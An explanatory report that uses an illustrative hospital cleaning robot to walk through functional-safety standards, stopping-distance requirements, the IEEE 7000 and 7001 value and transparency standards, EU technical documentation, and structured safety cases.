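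ISO 13849 sets the required performance level, from a to e, according to whether an injury could be serious, whether people are often exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. Clearly, the cleaning robot could seriously injure someone, and people are often exposed to it. If people could usually step aside, the robot would need level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Otherwise, it would need level e, which is ten times stricter. For an illustrative fleet of 1,000 robots that each work ten hours a day, the limit is about four dangerous failures a year at level d and about one every three years at level e. An auditor should therefore examine the maker's evidence that people can step aside, especially if it comes from healthy volunteers.

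These failure rates mainly describe hardware, which fails at random as it ages. Software doesn't wear out, so the standards require stricter development methods for it at higher levels, such as more thorough reviews and tests. Even a level e stopping function won't help a patient the detector fails to recognise, because a detector can miss someone without having a fault.

### Choosing a protective behaviour

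Under ISO 12100, the basic standard on the safety of machinery, designers should first remove the hazard or make it less dangerous, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings. The robot maker should therefore consider making the robot lighter or slower before relying on sensors; halving its speed, for example, cuts its braking distance to a quarter.

The robot will still need to detect people, and a detector based on machine learning is hard to verify. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing such a component with a simpler monitor that engineers can verify, and a verified way to reach a safe state. If the AI component fails without warning, the monitor detects the failure and triggers the safe state. The cleaning robot could have a laser scanner that stops it for any object within a set distance, whether or not the camera has recognised a person.

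In the paper's example, a car's AI component performs an ASIL D function and the monitor reaches only ASIL B. ISO 26262 lets designers divide an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, but if one reaches only ASIL B, the other must also reach ASIL B. The maker would therefore have to show that the AI reaches ASIL B, or build the monitor to ASIL D and make no safety claim for the AI.

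Independence also needs evidence. Farrell and colleagues describe a nuclear inspection project in which the safety system runs in parallel with the robot's control system and must be physically separate from it. Another team working on drones for inspecting mines carried out a dependent failure analysis, which looks for single causes that could disable several parts at once. For example, one splash of dirty water could blind both the cleaning robot's camera and its scanner if they sat side by side.

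Standards for AI in safety functions are still at an early stage. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives designers a way to classify AI by whether it makes the safety decision itself or only helps to develop the system, and by how far existing functional-safety methods can justify trusting it. The report contains no requirements, so a maker cannot conform to it. ISO and IEC have been working on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would contain requirements. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers safety problems that arise from AI.

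### When stopping is dangerous

The cleaning robot's brakes could be fail-safe in a simple mechanical sense if springs closed them and an electric current held them open, so that a power cut would stop the robot. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, distinguishes fail-safe systems from fault-tolerant ones. A fail-safe system may shut down the hazardous operation when it can no longer guarantee protection, while a fault-tolerant system keeps protecting after a component fails, for instance by using a spare.

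Shutting down works well when a system is safe doing nothing, a property Farrell and colleagues call passive safety. A robot standing in an empty corridor is passively safe, but a drone in flight falls if its rotors stop. The mine drones therefore had to retrace their path and land after failures such as a lost signal. Similarly, a driverless car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway could cause a crash.

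Even the cleaning robot can be unsafe when it stands still. It could hold a fire door open, or block a corridor while a team is bringing a defibrillator to a patient. If its spring brakes have locked, nobody can push it away. The maker could add a hand lever to release them, but on a ramp the released robot might roll into someone. A usable requirement would specify where the robot may stop after a fault, how it alerts staff, and how one nurse can move it.

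Some systems must keep working after a fault. Engineers call them fail-operational if they continue their function and fail-degraded if they continue with reduced performance. If one of two scanners failed, the cleaning robot could move slowly out of a doorway, at 0.2 m/s (an invented figure), and then stop. The designer would have to show that the remaining scanner is good enough for that speed, because otherwise leaving the doorway would itself be a hazard.

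According to its abstract, IEEE 7009-2024, the standard on fail-safe design, provides a baseline of specific methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms. Kenneth Wallace, who chairs the IEEE working group, calls it a "requirement-based framework" and says anyone can download it free through the IEEE GET Program. Going by these descriptions, a designer who follows the standard should at least be able to document which mechanism responds to a failure and what method produced that mechanism.

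The standard may not give buyers a way to grade a robot. StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* describes the standard as providing methods for rating how safely a system fails, "on a scale from weak to strong", but the scope that IEEE published with the finished standard does not mention a scale. A hospital that wants to put a grade in its purchase contract should first check whether the full text includes a scale.

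Conforming to IEEE 7009 would not establish conformity to the older functional-safety standards either. *7009X EB*, the list of 505 documents that the working group compiled to inform its work, includes several parts of IEC 61508, but Wallace cautions that a document's inclusion does not necessarily mean it influenced the standard.

IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* describes the interventions in P7009.1, a draft extension from the same group, as part of an operational safety management system. Such a system consists of the processes and responsibilities an organisation uses to control safety. If the hospital's robots began to skid, for example, an authorised person might lower their speed limit until the maker found the cause.

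### Setting the threshold

The robot's stopping distance has two parts. It first travels at full speed while its sensors, computer and brakes react, and then slows to a standstill. If v is its speed, t its reaction time and a its deceleration, then:

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

In this example the robot moves at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.3 s to react and brakes at 1.0 m/s². It travels 0.3 m before the brakes act and 0.5 m while braking, or 0.8 m altogether. If the maker wants a clearance of 0.2 m between the stopped robot and the person, the robot must trigger its stop when the person is 1.0 m away. All these figures are illustrative. The maker can now write:

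> On a dry, level floor, at speeds up to 1.0 m/s, the robot shall trigger a stop by the time it is 1.0 m from a stationary person in its path, and shall come to rest at least 0.2 m from that person.

An auditor can use a tape measure to show that a robot fails this requirement, but could not do so for "stops safely near people". The word "shall" also matters, because ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), which contains the text of IEEE 7000, uses "shall" for mandatory requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permission. If the maker had written "should", an auditor could not record a nonconformity when the robot stopped too late.

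The requirement also states the conditions under which it applies. Farrell and colleagues describe this common pattern as assumption and guarantee, in which the system guarantees some properties if others hold. Here the assumptions include a dry, level floor and a stationary person, and the guarantee is the 0.2 m clearance. If an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer applies, but the person in front of the robot still needs the clearance.

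The dry-floor assumption can fail because a robot that scrubs corridors wets the floor itself. If the wheels can brake at only 0.5 m/s² on a wet floor, the robot still travels 0.3 m while reacting but needs 1.0 m to brake, for a total of 1.3 m. If it triggers at 1.0 m, it will hit the person at about 0.55 m/s, more than half its original speed. The brakes would have worked, and the log would show that the robot triggered at the specified distance.

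The maker could raise the trigger distance to 1.5 m, which would restore the clearance but make the robot stop more often for people it would not have hit. It could instead limit the speed to 0.75 m/s on wet floors, where the robot would then stop in just under 0.8 m. The robot would then need a reliable way to detect water, which adds another component that can fail. A cautious maker would apply the wet-floor limit everywhere and accept slower cleaning, because an auditor would then have one fewer sensor to check.

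The assumption that the person stands still is just as important. The robot takes 1.3 s to stop on a dry floor, during which someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s would cover about 2.1 m. To stop 0.2 m short of that person, the robot would have to trigger its stop when they were roughly 3.1 m away. With that trigger distance, it might hardly ever move in a busy corridor. The maker could reasonably argue that a walking person can usually avoid a slow robot, but this does not hold for a patient who is confused or cannot see well. The specification should therefore include a separate requirement for approaching people and give the maker's reasons for the distance it chose.

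Numerical thresholds also allow checks while a system is running. Farrell and colleagues describe a case study in which researchers monitored the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator in a simulated warehouse. The researchers took the limits from standards on robots that work alongside people. A program can perform such a check many times a second, but only if someone has first specified the distance and how to measure it. For the cleaning robot, "1.0 m away" should be measured from the front of its bumper to the nearest part of the person, including an outstretched foot.

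### Linking the requirement to a test and an owner

A threshold is only useful to an auditor if the maker has also decided how to test it. Farrell and colleagues recommend specifying testability requirements so that the finished system supports diagnosis and assurance. The cleaning robot might need a port that outputs the measured distance and when the brakes received their command. Without it, testers could see that the robot stopped too late but not whether the sensors or the brakes caused the delay. Adding the port after the electronics are in production would be expensive.

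The tests should include the real machine. One team in the workshop report wrote 20 requirements for a robotic arm that grasps space debris, and expressed them in a restricted form of English that software can analyse. Some requirements seemed satisfactory in simulation, but experiments on a physical testbed revealed hardware limitations. The same could happen with the cleaning robot if its simulation assumed new tyres.

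Each requirement also needs an owner, a named person or role with the authority to change the design or delay a release. If the braking engineer owns the deceleration figure and a purchasing manager switches to cheaper tyres, someone must be responsible for asking whether 1.0 m/s² is still right. The finished record might look like this:

| Entry | Illustrative record for the cleaning robot |
|---|---|
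| Hazard | The robot hits a person in a corridor |
| Risk | Serious injury possible; people present all day; some cannot step aside |
| Behaviour | Brake to a standstill |
| Threshold | Trigger at 1.0 m; come to rest at least 0.2 m away |
| Assumptions | Speed up to 1.0 m/s; reaction within 0.3 s; deceleration of at least 1.0 m/s²; dry, level floor; stationary person |
| If the floor is wet | Limit speed to 0.75 m/s |
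| Test | Repeated stops on dry and wet hospital flooring, with new and worn tyres, for targets that represent standing, seated and lying people |
| Owner | Head of braking and sensing, who can block a release |

An auditor can start at any row and trace it to another. If a test used only dry flooring, the row on wet floors has no supporting evidence. The record should also explain why the clearance is 0.2 m, because that figure is an assumption in the calculation and can't be derived from the physics.

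### From values to requirements

The choice of clearance depends partly on what patients value. IEEE 7000-2021 sets out a process for turning the values of stakeholders, the people a system affects, into requirements, and it mentions a nursing-home care robot as a possible use. It does not cover health, security and safety in detail, because other standards already do, so a robot maker would need it in addition to the functional-safety standards.

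*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains the method. The project team and a broad group of stakeholders consider what good or harm the system would do if many people used it, how it would affect people's character in the long run, and which principles the team wants to preserve. They group the answers into core values, such as privacy, and more specific value qualities, such as informed consent. The organisation's executives and stakeholder representatives rank the groups. The team then turns each pair of core value and value quality into an "ethical value requirement", identifies threats to it, and chooses controls against those threats.

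Suppose patients report that robots frighten them by coming too close. The core value might be peace of mind, and the value quality might be not feeling crowded. The requirement could be that the robot stops at least 0.5 m from a patient. One threat is that the robot needs 0.8 m to stop from full speed, so a stop triggered 1.0 m from a patient would leave a gap of only 0.2 m. A control would be to limit its speed on wards to 0.7 m/s. It could then stop within about 0.46 m on a dry floor, leaving more than half a metre. The patients' reports would thus have given engineers a reason to lower the robot's speed that braking tests alone would not have provided.

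The team records the whole chain in a Value Register, with numbers linking the entries. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend giving each ethical value requirement, where possible, testable thresholds that testers and certifiers can use later. An auditor could trace the robot's speed limit back to the patients' complaint, or find that the complaint never led to a requirement.

Critics can object that a company could follow such a process faithfully and still choose poor values. A robot maker might consult patients, record their fears, rank fast cleaning above peace of mind, and keep the 0.2 m clearance. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, using IEEE 7000 "cannot guarantee" an ethical system, because the result depends on the moral capabilities and choices of the people who use the standard and on the organisation's commitment to act on the recommendations.

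Defenders can reply that the process limits those choices. The ranking must consider existing ethical guidelines, whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm, whether it uses people merely as a means, and whether leaders can accept responsibility for the priorities. In Spiekermann and Winkler's example of a location-tracking system in a fashion shop, students who talked to elderly customers found that the customers valued helpfulness above privacy. Checking that ranking against the law could move privacy back up, or at least high enough for the system to comply.

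These criteria would exclude some bad choices, but most are too loose to settle a dispute. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a faster robot causes "unnecessary" harm. A better reply to the objection is that the method lets an organisation show its priorities to users, auditors and government agencies, who can then object to them. This works only if the organisation lets them see the register. Conformity to IEEE 7000 therefore doesn't prove that an organisation's values are good, but the register can still be useful. The minimum level of protection has to come from elsewhere, such as safety law or the hospital's contract.

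The evidence for the method comes mostly from people who helped create it. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the IEEE 7000 working group, and Winkler was a member. They report that stakeholders in three case studies identified an average of 16 to 19 values each, and that students who examined a telemedicine start-up found 54 possible violations of values and 63 values that its platform could promote. They report that the method detects ten times as many harms to values as ordinary development. These results suggest that the method produces longer lists of values and harms, which helps at the hazard stage, but they don't show that companies then make better choices.

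Another of their case studies, also with a telemedicine company, showed that managers are less willing to change a system's purpose if they decided on it before the exercise started. A robot maker that consulted patients only after promising hospitals a cleaning speed of 1.0 m/s would probably find reasons to keep that speed. An auditor can look for this by comparing the dates in the Value Register with those on the sales contracts.

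## Choosing how transparent the system must be

Once the maker has written a requirement for stopping, it must decide how much the robot and its designers will reveal about why the robot stops or fails to stop. A nurse who finds the robot stopped in a doorway needs a simple reason, but someone investigating a collision needs to know what the sensors measured in the seconds before it. IEEE 7001-2021 lets a maker choose a level of transparency for each group of people and lets an assessor check whether the system reaches it. IEEE approved the standard in December 2021, published it in March 2022 and offers the text free (IEEE, 2022).

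IEEE 7001 covers robots and vehicles as well as software such as chatbots and medical diagnosis programs. According to its catalogue entry on Standard.no, it also covers systems that use machine learning and the data that trained them, but not the transparency of one system to another. It sets requirements and lets designers decide how to meet them.

Winfield and colleagues explain the levels in most detail, but their 2021 paper describes a draft and shortens the levels to fit robots. The published version still has five groups of stakeholders and five levels for each, which IEEE describes as ranging from minimally acceptable to stringent. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) used the August 2021 draft to study the users' levels and found no significant changes in the published text that affected that study. A maker who takes the other groups' levels from the 2021 paper should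 check them against the published text before putting them in a contract.

### The definition and the scale

The draft's definition of transparency requires information to be honest, concern causes and make sense to its recipient. A log of raw sensor readings might be honest and reveal causes, but a patient could not understand it. The August 2021 draft replaced "honest" with "truthful" and warned against accurate information framed in a misleading way. A maker would go against that warning by advertising "no recorded collisions" for a robot whose log could not record collisions.

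The five groups are users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For the cleaning robot, the users are the staff who operate it, and the public includes patients and visitors in the corridor.

Each group has its own scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5. Each level from 1 to 5 describes a property, and the assessor decides only whether the property is demonstrably present. A robot whose log lacks times and dates therefore fails level 2 for investigators, even if the log contains everything else.

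The working group chose to write levels that would challenge designers, rather than levels that most well-designed systems of the time would already have met. Level 1 contains features that good systems already had or that makers could easily add, while some of the higher levels depend on unfinished research.

The investigators' levels show how the scale works. The last column is an invented example in which the cleaning robot hits a patient.

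| Level | Requirement for a robot | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Only what witnesses remember |
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, for playback | The patient was standing by a white wall |
| 2 | A dated and timed log of sensor inputs, user commands, and outputs to motors and brakes | The scanner measured 0.9 m, but the brakes received no command |
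| 3 | A log as at level 2 that follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions | The software decided to continue along the corridor |
| 4 | A log as at level 3 that includes the reasons for those decisions | The software had classified the patient as part of the wall |
| 5 | In addition, tools from the designers that help investigators visualise the log | How the readings and decisions fitted together, second by second |

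These levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 3 also meets levels 1 and 2. This makes sense because a recorded reason is of little use without the decision it explains and the sensor readings behind that decision.

The users' levels are different ways of explaining a system, and one can replace another, so they are not cumulative. In the 2021 paper, level 1 is a user manual and level 2 is an interactive visualisation or simulation. At level 3 the robot can answer the question "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it can answer "what would you do if...?" The paper leaves level 5 undefined, but the August 2021 draft describes it as a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context. An assessment has to list every users' level that a system meets, since a robot could reach level 3 without having a manual.

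For certifiers, the lowest level requires the maker to document how it verified and validated the system, including at least a technical specification. At level 2 the maker describes the system and its validation, and at level 3 it adds a high-level model, such as a simulation. Higher transparency may require the source code and everything needed to repeat the tests. For a system that learns, the maker also provides the composition and origin of the training data, from which a certifier could, for example, count the images showing people in wheelchairs. Winfield and colleagues do not assign these further items to particular levels.

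### Specifying and assessing transparency

The standard has two procedures. A System Transparency Specification sets the required levels before or during design, and a System Transparency Assessment determines which levels an existing system meets.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the first with nextVac, a fictional maker of domestic robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell to hospitals, clinics and care homes. The company visits these places, discusses their needs with staff and cleaning contractors, and writes the transparency specification. It then drafts a product design, assesses its ethical risks under BS 8611, and repeats the process until the design is feasible and deals with the risks. The corridor-cleaning robot is similar enough that its maker can start from nextVac's transparency levels.

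To illustrate the second, they assessed RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with a chatbot, motorised limbs, and cameras that recognise faces.

| Group | Levels specified for the hospital robot | Levels found for RoboTED |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: a manual on use and maintenance, and an interactive online guide | 1 and 2: a manual for parents, and an interactive guide for parents and children |
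| Public | 1 and 2: an obviously mechanical design, with lights and sounds to indicate what it is doing; visible cues to its sensors, and public information on stored data | 1: an announcement that it is a robot when it starts or wakes |
| Certifiers | 3: safety certification, descriptions of the system and its validation, and a simulation | 2: certification under a toy safety standard, and descriptions of the system and its validation |
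| Investigators | 3: a log that includes high-level decisions | 2: a log of inputs, commands and outputs |
| Lawyers | 4: certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and complete audit trails for all three | 2: an ethical risk assessment |

The hospital robot doesn't need users' levels 3 and 4 because it has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. Winfield and colleagues give a similar reason for not requiring investigators' levels 4 and 5, and add that the robot will not learn. For the other three groups, they describe what each chosen level provides but don't explain why the company stops there. The lawyers' level is probably high because it was easy to reach. It depends on how the company runs itself, and nextVac already had a quality certificate and ethical governance. The numbers therefore can't be compared between groups or meaningfully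 averaged.

The cleaning robot's maker should check whether the investigators' level suits its own robot before copying it. This robot also has few behaviours, but it finds people with a detector that was trained on examples before sale. A level 3 log would show that the software decided to continue towards a patient. It might not show whether the detector missed the patient, or whether it detected the patient but another part of the software misjudged the distance. An engineer would repair these two faults differently, so the maker has good reason to ask for level 4, at least for decisions about stopping.

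The transparency level for certifiers also depends on the choice of safety standard, because a maker could show a certifier every document and still have tested the robot against the wrong requirements. Winfield and colleagues suggest ISO 10218, which they acknowledge is a generic standard for industrial robots. Winfield and Studley name ISO 13482 as the standard for personal care robots in hospitals and care homes, and IEC 63327 covers commercial floor-cleaning machines.

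RoboTED has lower levels than the hospital robot for every group except users. Its assessment cites evidence of features the bear already has, whereas nextVac's specification gives requirements for a product that doesn't exist yet. An earlier ethical risk assessment found that RoboTED kept no event log, and recommended adding a recorder. The transparency assessment assumes that the makers added one, because otherwise the bear could not have reached level 2 for investigators.

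A transparency assessment does not show whether the levels are high enough. For example, RoboTED's cameras can recognise a visiting child, but level 1 transparency for the public only requires the bear to identify itself as a machine, so the child's parents might not learn what it records.

### What "compliant with IEEE 7001" means

In the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. A cleaning robot with a good user manual could therefore be "compliant with IEEE 7001" even if it had no log and its maker showed certifiers nothing, so the hospital would learn almost nothing from reading that phrase on a brochure.

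Winfield and colleagues call a bare statement of compliance misleading and want makers to report the result for each group. A hospital should therefore ask for the levels for all five groups and the supporting evidence, and write the levels it needs into the contract. It should also check which scheme any "level" comes from, because IEEE has a separate certification scheme for transparency, CertifAIEd, with up to three levels of criteria of its own (IEEE, 2022).

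Even a full set of levels depends on the assessor's judgment. In *AI Watch*, a review for the European Commission's research centre, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) found that the October 2021 draft defined the levels well, but that words such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible" needed more precise definitions if assessors were to apply them uniformly. They also doubted that assessors could systematically check the highest levels, such as those that demand explanations in natural language. Even at level 1, a software engineer with 30 years' experience, interviewed by Schor and colleagues, could not answer yes or no to whether he had provided accessible information, because the level didn't specify who the users were or what they needed to know.

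The test also checks only whether a function is present. Suppose the cleaning robot had a button that displayed the reason for its last stop, and the display always read "person ahead". The robot would pass, but the message would be false after a stop caused by a sensor fault. The definition of transparency excludes false information, so a careful assessor would trigger several kinds of stop and compare each message with the log.

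### Choosing a level without a rule

IEEE 7001 has no rule for deriving a transparency level from risk, unlike ISO 13849, which has one for performance levels. Two makers of identical cleaning robots could choose levels 2 and 4 for investigators, and both could comply.

Winfield and colleagues reply that the right level varies greatly with the system and its use, and that an ethical risk assessment should guide the choice. They expect safety-critical systems generally to need higher levels. This is reasonable for a standard that covers both toys and driverless cars, since any single formula would probably suit neither. Winfield and colleagues also saw the standard as an "umbrella" under which other groups would write more precise versions for fields such as healthcare. But IEEE lists no active projects for the working group, so hospitals don't yet have a healthcare version from that group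 that sets a minimum level.

The best substitute is a written reason for not choosing a higher level, which nextVac gives for users and investigators. An auditor can check such a reason. For example, a maker might justify level 3 by stating that its robot does not learn. If the maker later began retraining the robot's person detector on data from the wards, that reason would no longer hold and the maker would have to reconsider the level.

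Legal requirements can also guide the choice. Soler Garrido and colleagues scored how well the draft covered the Commission's proposed AI Act, with 1 meaning full coverage at the best level of detail. The draft scored 0.75 for record keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for transparency. Transparency scored low partly because the proposed Act required particular items in the instructions for use, while the draft mostly concerned explanations of behaviour. The scores are the reviewers' judgments and predate the final law, but they suggest that a maker preparing for the Act would benefit most from the investigators' levels.

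For transparency, Soler Garrido and colleagues pointed to a planned international classification of the information that people need about AI systems. It has since become a European standard. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* describes it as organising that information by stakeholders' needs and objectives. The cleaning robot's maker could use it to decide what the manual should contain, and IEEE 7001 to decide whether a manual is enough.

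### Privacy, security and trade secrets

More transparency for one person can mean less privacy for another. nextVac promises that its log will contain no personal data, but level 1 for investigators requires a recording of the robot's surroundings, and because the levels are cumulative, level 3 requires it too. In a hospital, an ordinary video recording would show patients. Storing only the outlines measured by the cleaning robot's laser scanner would protect them better. But if the robot hit a patient in a white gown, the outlines would not show an investigator that the gown was white, which might be why the camera missed the patient.

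Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy is often a first line of defence against attackers. At level 2 for the public, for example, cues on the robot's body show where its sensors are, which could help a vandal cover them with tape. Winfield and colleagues recommend linking transparency statements closely to information security standards, and they expect a system with transparent security to disclose its methods for protecting sensitive information. A hospital could then check, without receiving the key, that the maker encrypts the robot's log.

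Winfield and colleagues don't discuss trade secrets, but having separate transparency levels for each group makes them easier to protect. A maker can show its source code to a certifier under a confidentiality agreement and give the public only a plain account of what the robot records. This works less well after an accident, when an injured patient's lawyer may want the same code and the maker has a strong reason to refuse. The standard can establish which level the maker has reached, but only a contract or a court can force the maker to disclose more.

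### Recording the reasons of a neural network

Level 4 for investigators is easy to understand when the system is a conventional program. If a robot's rule is to stop for any object within 1.0 m, it can log the rule and the measured distance, which together explain why it stopped. A neural network has no such rule to log, because it combines its inputs using very many numerical weights set during training. An investigator could not tell from a complete list of those weights why the network failed to recognise a patient.

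Developers can add software that explains a system's result afterwards, but the explanation may be wrong. According to a draft ISO/IEC document quoted by Soler Garrido and colleagues, researchers do not yet know whether the explanations from some of these methods represent how the system reached its result. Members of the IEEE working group debated a similar problem. A plain log can be hard to understand, but an explanation generated by the system is an interpretation and can introduce bias or error. Winfield and colleagues also cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model.

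They admit that some of the higher levels need techniques that were not ready for use, but argue that an assessment is valuable even when a learning system does badly, because it exposes the gaps. This is persuasive if the maker publishes the result. If a hospital knew that the cleaning robot could not record why its detector made mistakes, it could insist on a laser scanner as a backup. It would be easy to log why the scanner stopped the robot, but the robot would not reach level 4 unless it also logged the reasons for its other high-level decisions.

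Level 3 requires a log that follows an existing open or industry standard. No such standard existed for robots in general in 2021, so nextVac had specified a level that it could not yet reach. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) has since offered a draft open standard for recording sensor data, actuator data and control decisions. Winfield and Studley define social robots as those that work with people or close to them, which would include the cleaning robot. A maker that relied on the draft would still have to persuade the assessor that a draft counts as an existing standard.

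### Use since publication

Few applications of IEEE 7001 have been published. The standard's entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, *IEEE 7001-2021*, lists no use cases. The University of Bath's research portal records 95 citations of the paper by Winfield and colleagues, so researchers know of the standard, but the paper's two worked examples are fictional. *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, by McGinn, Scott and colleagues, covers a real case similar to the cleaning robot. It explores how to combine the risk assessment method of BS 8611 with a tool called an ethics canvas. That method identifies ethical risks but doesn't assign levels of transparency.

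The main study of how designers respond to the levels had discouraging results. In late 2021, Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them. Each interviewee considered one of levels 1 to 3 for users in a scenario adapted from the standard, about either moderating online videos or scoring loan applicants. The standard recommends all three levels in both scenarios, but only four interviewees found their level appropriate. Eleven found it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate. One objected that telling applicants why they were refused a loan would only frustrate them unless they also learned how to improve their score. A nurse might be similarly frustrated by a robot that explained why it was blocking a doorway but not how to move it.

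The survey also casts doubt on the standard's claim that the users' levels typically get harder to reach at each step. Half of the 32 people who rated level 2, interactive training material, called it difficult to provide, compared with 11 of 31 for level 3 and 12 of 31 for level 4. Since the users' levels are not cumulative, a maker can skip level 2 if another form of explanation is easier to build and more useful on the ward.

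The sample was small, came partly from the lead author's own contacts and was mostly European. The interviews concerned software and its users, so the results don't show whether the investigators' levels suit robots. A more useful experiment for a hospital would be to stage one collision, give separate teams of investigators the robot's log at level 2, 3 or 4, and compare how many at each level found the cause.

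## Assembling the technical file and the safety case

After setting its requirements and transparency levels, the maker has to give its evidence to people who took no part in the design. Most makers need two documents for this. A technical file holds the descriptions, data records and test reports that the law requires, and a safety case explains why the evidence shows that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

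### The AI Act's technical documentation

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, clearly enough for authorities and notified bodies to check. The Commission must provide a simplified form, which small companies may use.

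Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the technical file. The provider must describe the system's intended purpose, hardware, software versions and instructions for use. The provider must also explain how it developed the system, including the main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, any trade-offs, and where the training data came from. The file must contain the testing procedures, the measures of accuracy and robustness, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Other entries cover risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity, changes to the system, the harmonised standards the provider applied, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

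Some of these entries give an auditor something specific to look for. For example, the provider must state the system's accuracy for the particular groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. Suppose, in an invented example, that 1% of the people a detector encounters use wheelchairs, and that it detects 99.9% of people overall. It could reach that overall figure while missing one in twenty wheelchair users.

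Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents and any decisions by notified bodies available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Each member state must also decide how the documents will remain available if a provider goes bankrupt, as a robotics start-up well might.

The cleaning robot falls under the Machinery Regulation, which has its own list of technical documentation, also in an Annex IV, and also requires the manufacturer to keep it for at least ten years. If sensor data control an autonomous machine's safety functions, the file must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and how the manufacturer developed, tested and validated it. A national authority can demand the safety software's source code if it gives reasons. A manufacturer that already follows the AI Act's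 longer list will probably have less to add when the Commission writes the machinery requirements for high-risk AI.

Both lists specify what goes into the file but give much less detail on how the pieces fit together. A maker could supply 400 signed test reports without indicating whether any of them covers operation on a wet floor, and the authority would have to work that out.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

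A safety case connects claims about a system to the evidence for them. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, trace the idea to British rules that required chemical plants to explain in writing how they controlled major hazards. They divide a safety case into claims about the system, evidence such as analyses and test results, and a rationale that explains how the evidence supports the claims. Fratrik and Nneji (2020) express the same structure as three questions a safety case must answer: "What does safe mean?", "Why do we think it's safe?" and "Where's the data?"

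The author starts with a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. The argument is usually inductive, as Wagner and Carlan point out, so the evidence makes the conclusion more credible without proving it. A thousand successful stops are good evidence that the robot will stop next time, but it could still fail if the next person is on crutches and none of the earlier ones were.

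Claims also depend on context and assumptions. Context, such as the type of building and the robot's top speed, defines what a claim refers to. An assumption is a statement the author treats as true without supporting it in the argument, for instance that hospital staff will report a damaged sensor. If an assumption is false, the claims that rest on it lose their support, however good the test results are.

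Many safety engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. A rectangle contains a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram contains a strategy, which explains how the author divided a goal into smaller ones. A circle refers to an item of evidence, called a solution. Context goes in a box with rounded ends, and an assumption goes in an oval marked A. Solid-headed arrows lead from each goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows lead to context and assumptions.

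The notation makes gaps visible, because a branch that ends in a goal has no evidence beneath it. The notation doesn't show whether the evidence is good, so some engineers write a separate confidence argument, which explains why a reader should trust the tests and analyses. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), on structuring safety cases for automated vehicles, draws on earlier work that separates confidence arguments from arguments about risk and about operation.

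### An argument for the robot's stop

A small part of the cleaning robot's safety case might read as follows. All the figures are illustrative.

| Part of the argument | Text |
|---|---|
| Top claim | When a person is standing, sitting or lying still in its path, the robot comes to rest at least 0.2 m away |
| Context | Level hospital corridors; speed up to 1.0 m/s on dry floors and 0.75 m/s on wet floors |
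| Strategy | Argue separately about detection, braking and faults |
| Sub-claim on detection | The robot triggers a stop by the time it is 1.0 m from the person |
| Evidence | Tests with standing, seated and lying targets; a record of the kinds of people in the training images |
| Sub-claim on braking | After the trigger, the robot comes to rest within 0.8 m |
| Evidence | Stops on dry and wet hospital flooring, with new and worn tyres |
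| Sub-claim on faults | A fault in a sensor, the computer or the power supply does not prevent the stop |
| Evidence | Tests with parts deliberately disabled; an analysis of single causes that could disable several parts |
| Assumption | The hospital's floors give at least as much grip as the flooring in the tests |
| Doubt | The detector may miss a person in a white gown in front of a white wall |

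The sub-claims on detection and braking together give the 0.2 m clearance in the top claim. If the doubt is justified, the detection claim is false and the top claim loses its support, even if the brakes work perfectly. The maker could address the doubt by testing white gowns against white walls, or by adding a laser scanner and supplying evidence for it.

The assumption that the braking tests represent the hospital's corridors could fail without any change to the robot, for example if the hospital switched to a shinier floor polish. Someone therefore has to be responsible for checking the assumption, perhaps by measuring floor grip in each hospital before delivery and asking the hospital to report changes to its floors.

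An auditor should also notice that the top claim covers only people who are keeping still. The requirement for people who are approaching needs its own argument, and a brochure that shortened the top claim to "stops for people" would mislead.

### Tracing a requirement to its test record

An argument is only as good as the records it refers to. For the wet-floor requirement, the trail from hazard to test record might look like this:

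| Record | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard H-07 | The robot hits a person in a corridor |
| Requirement R-12 | On a wet, level floor, the robot comes to rest at least 0.2 m from a stationary person |
| Design decision D-31 | The software limits the speed on wet floors to 0.75 m/s |
| Test T-58 | Twenty stops on wet hospital flooring with worn tyres |
| Test record, 4 March | All twenty stops passed; smallest clearance 0.44 m; software version 2.1 |
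| Release record, 2 May | The robot goes on sale with software version 2.3 |

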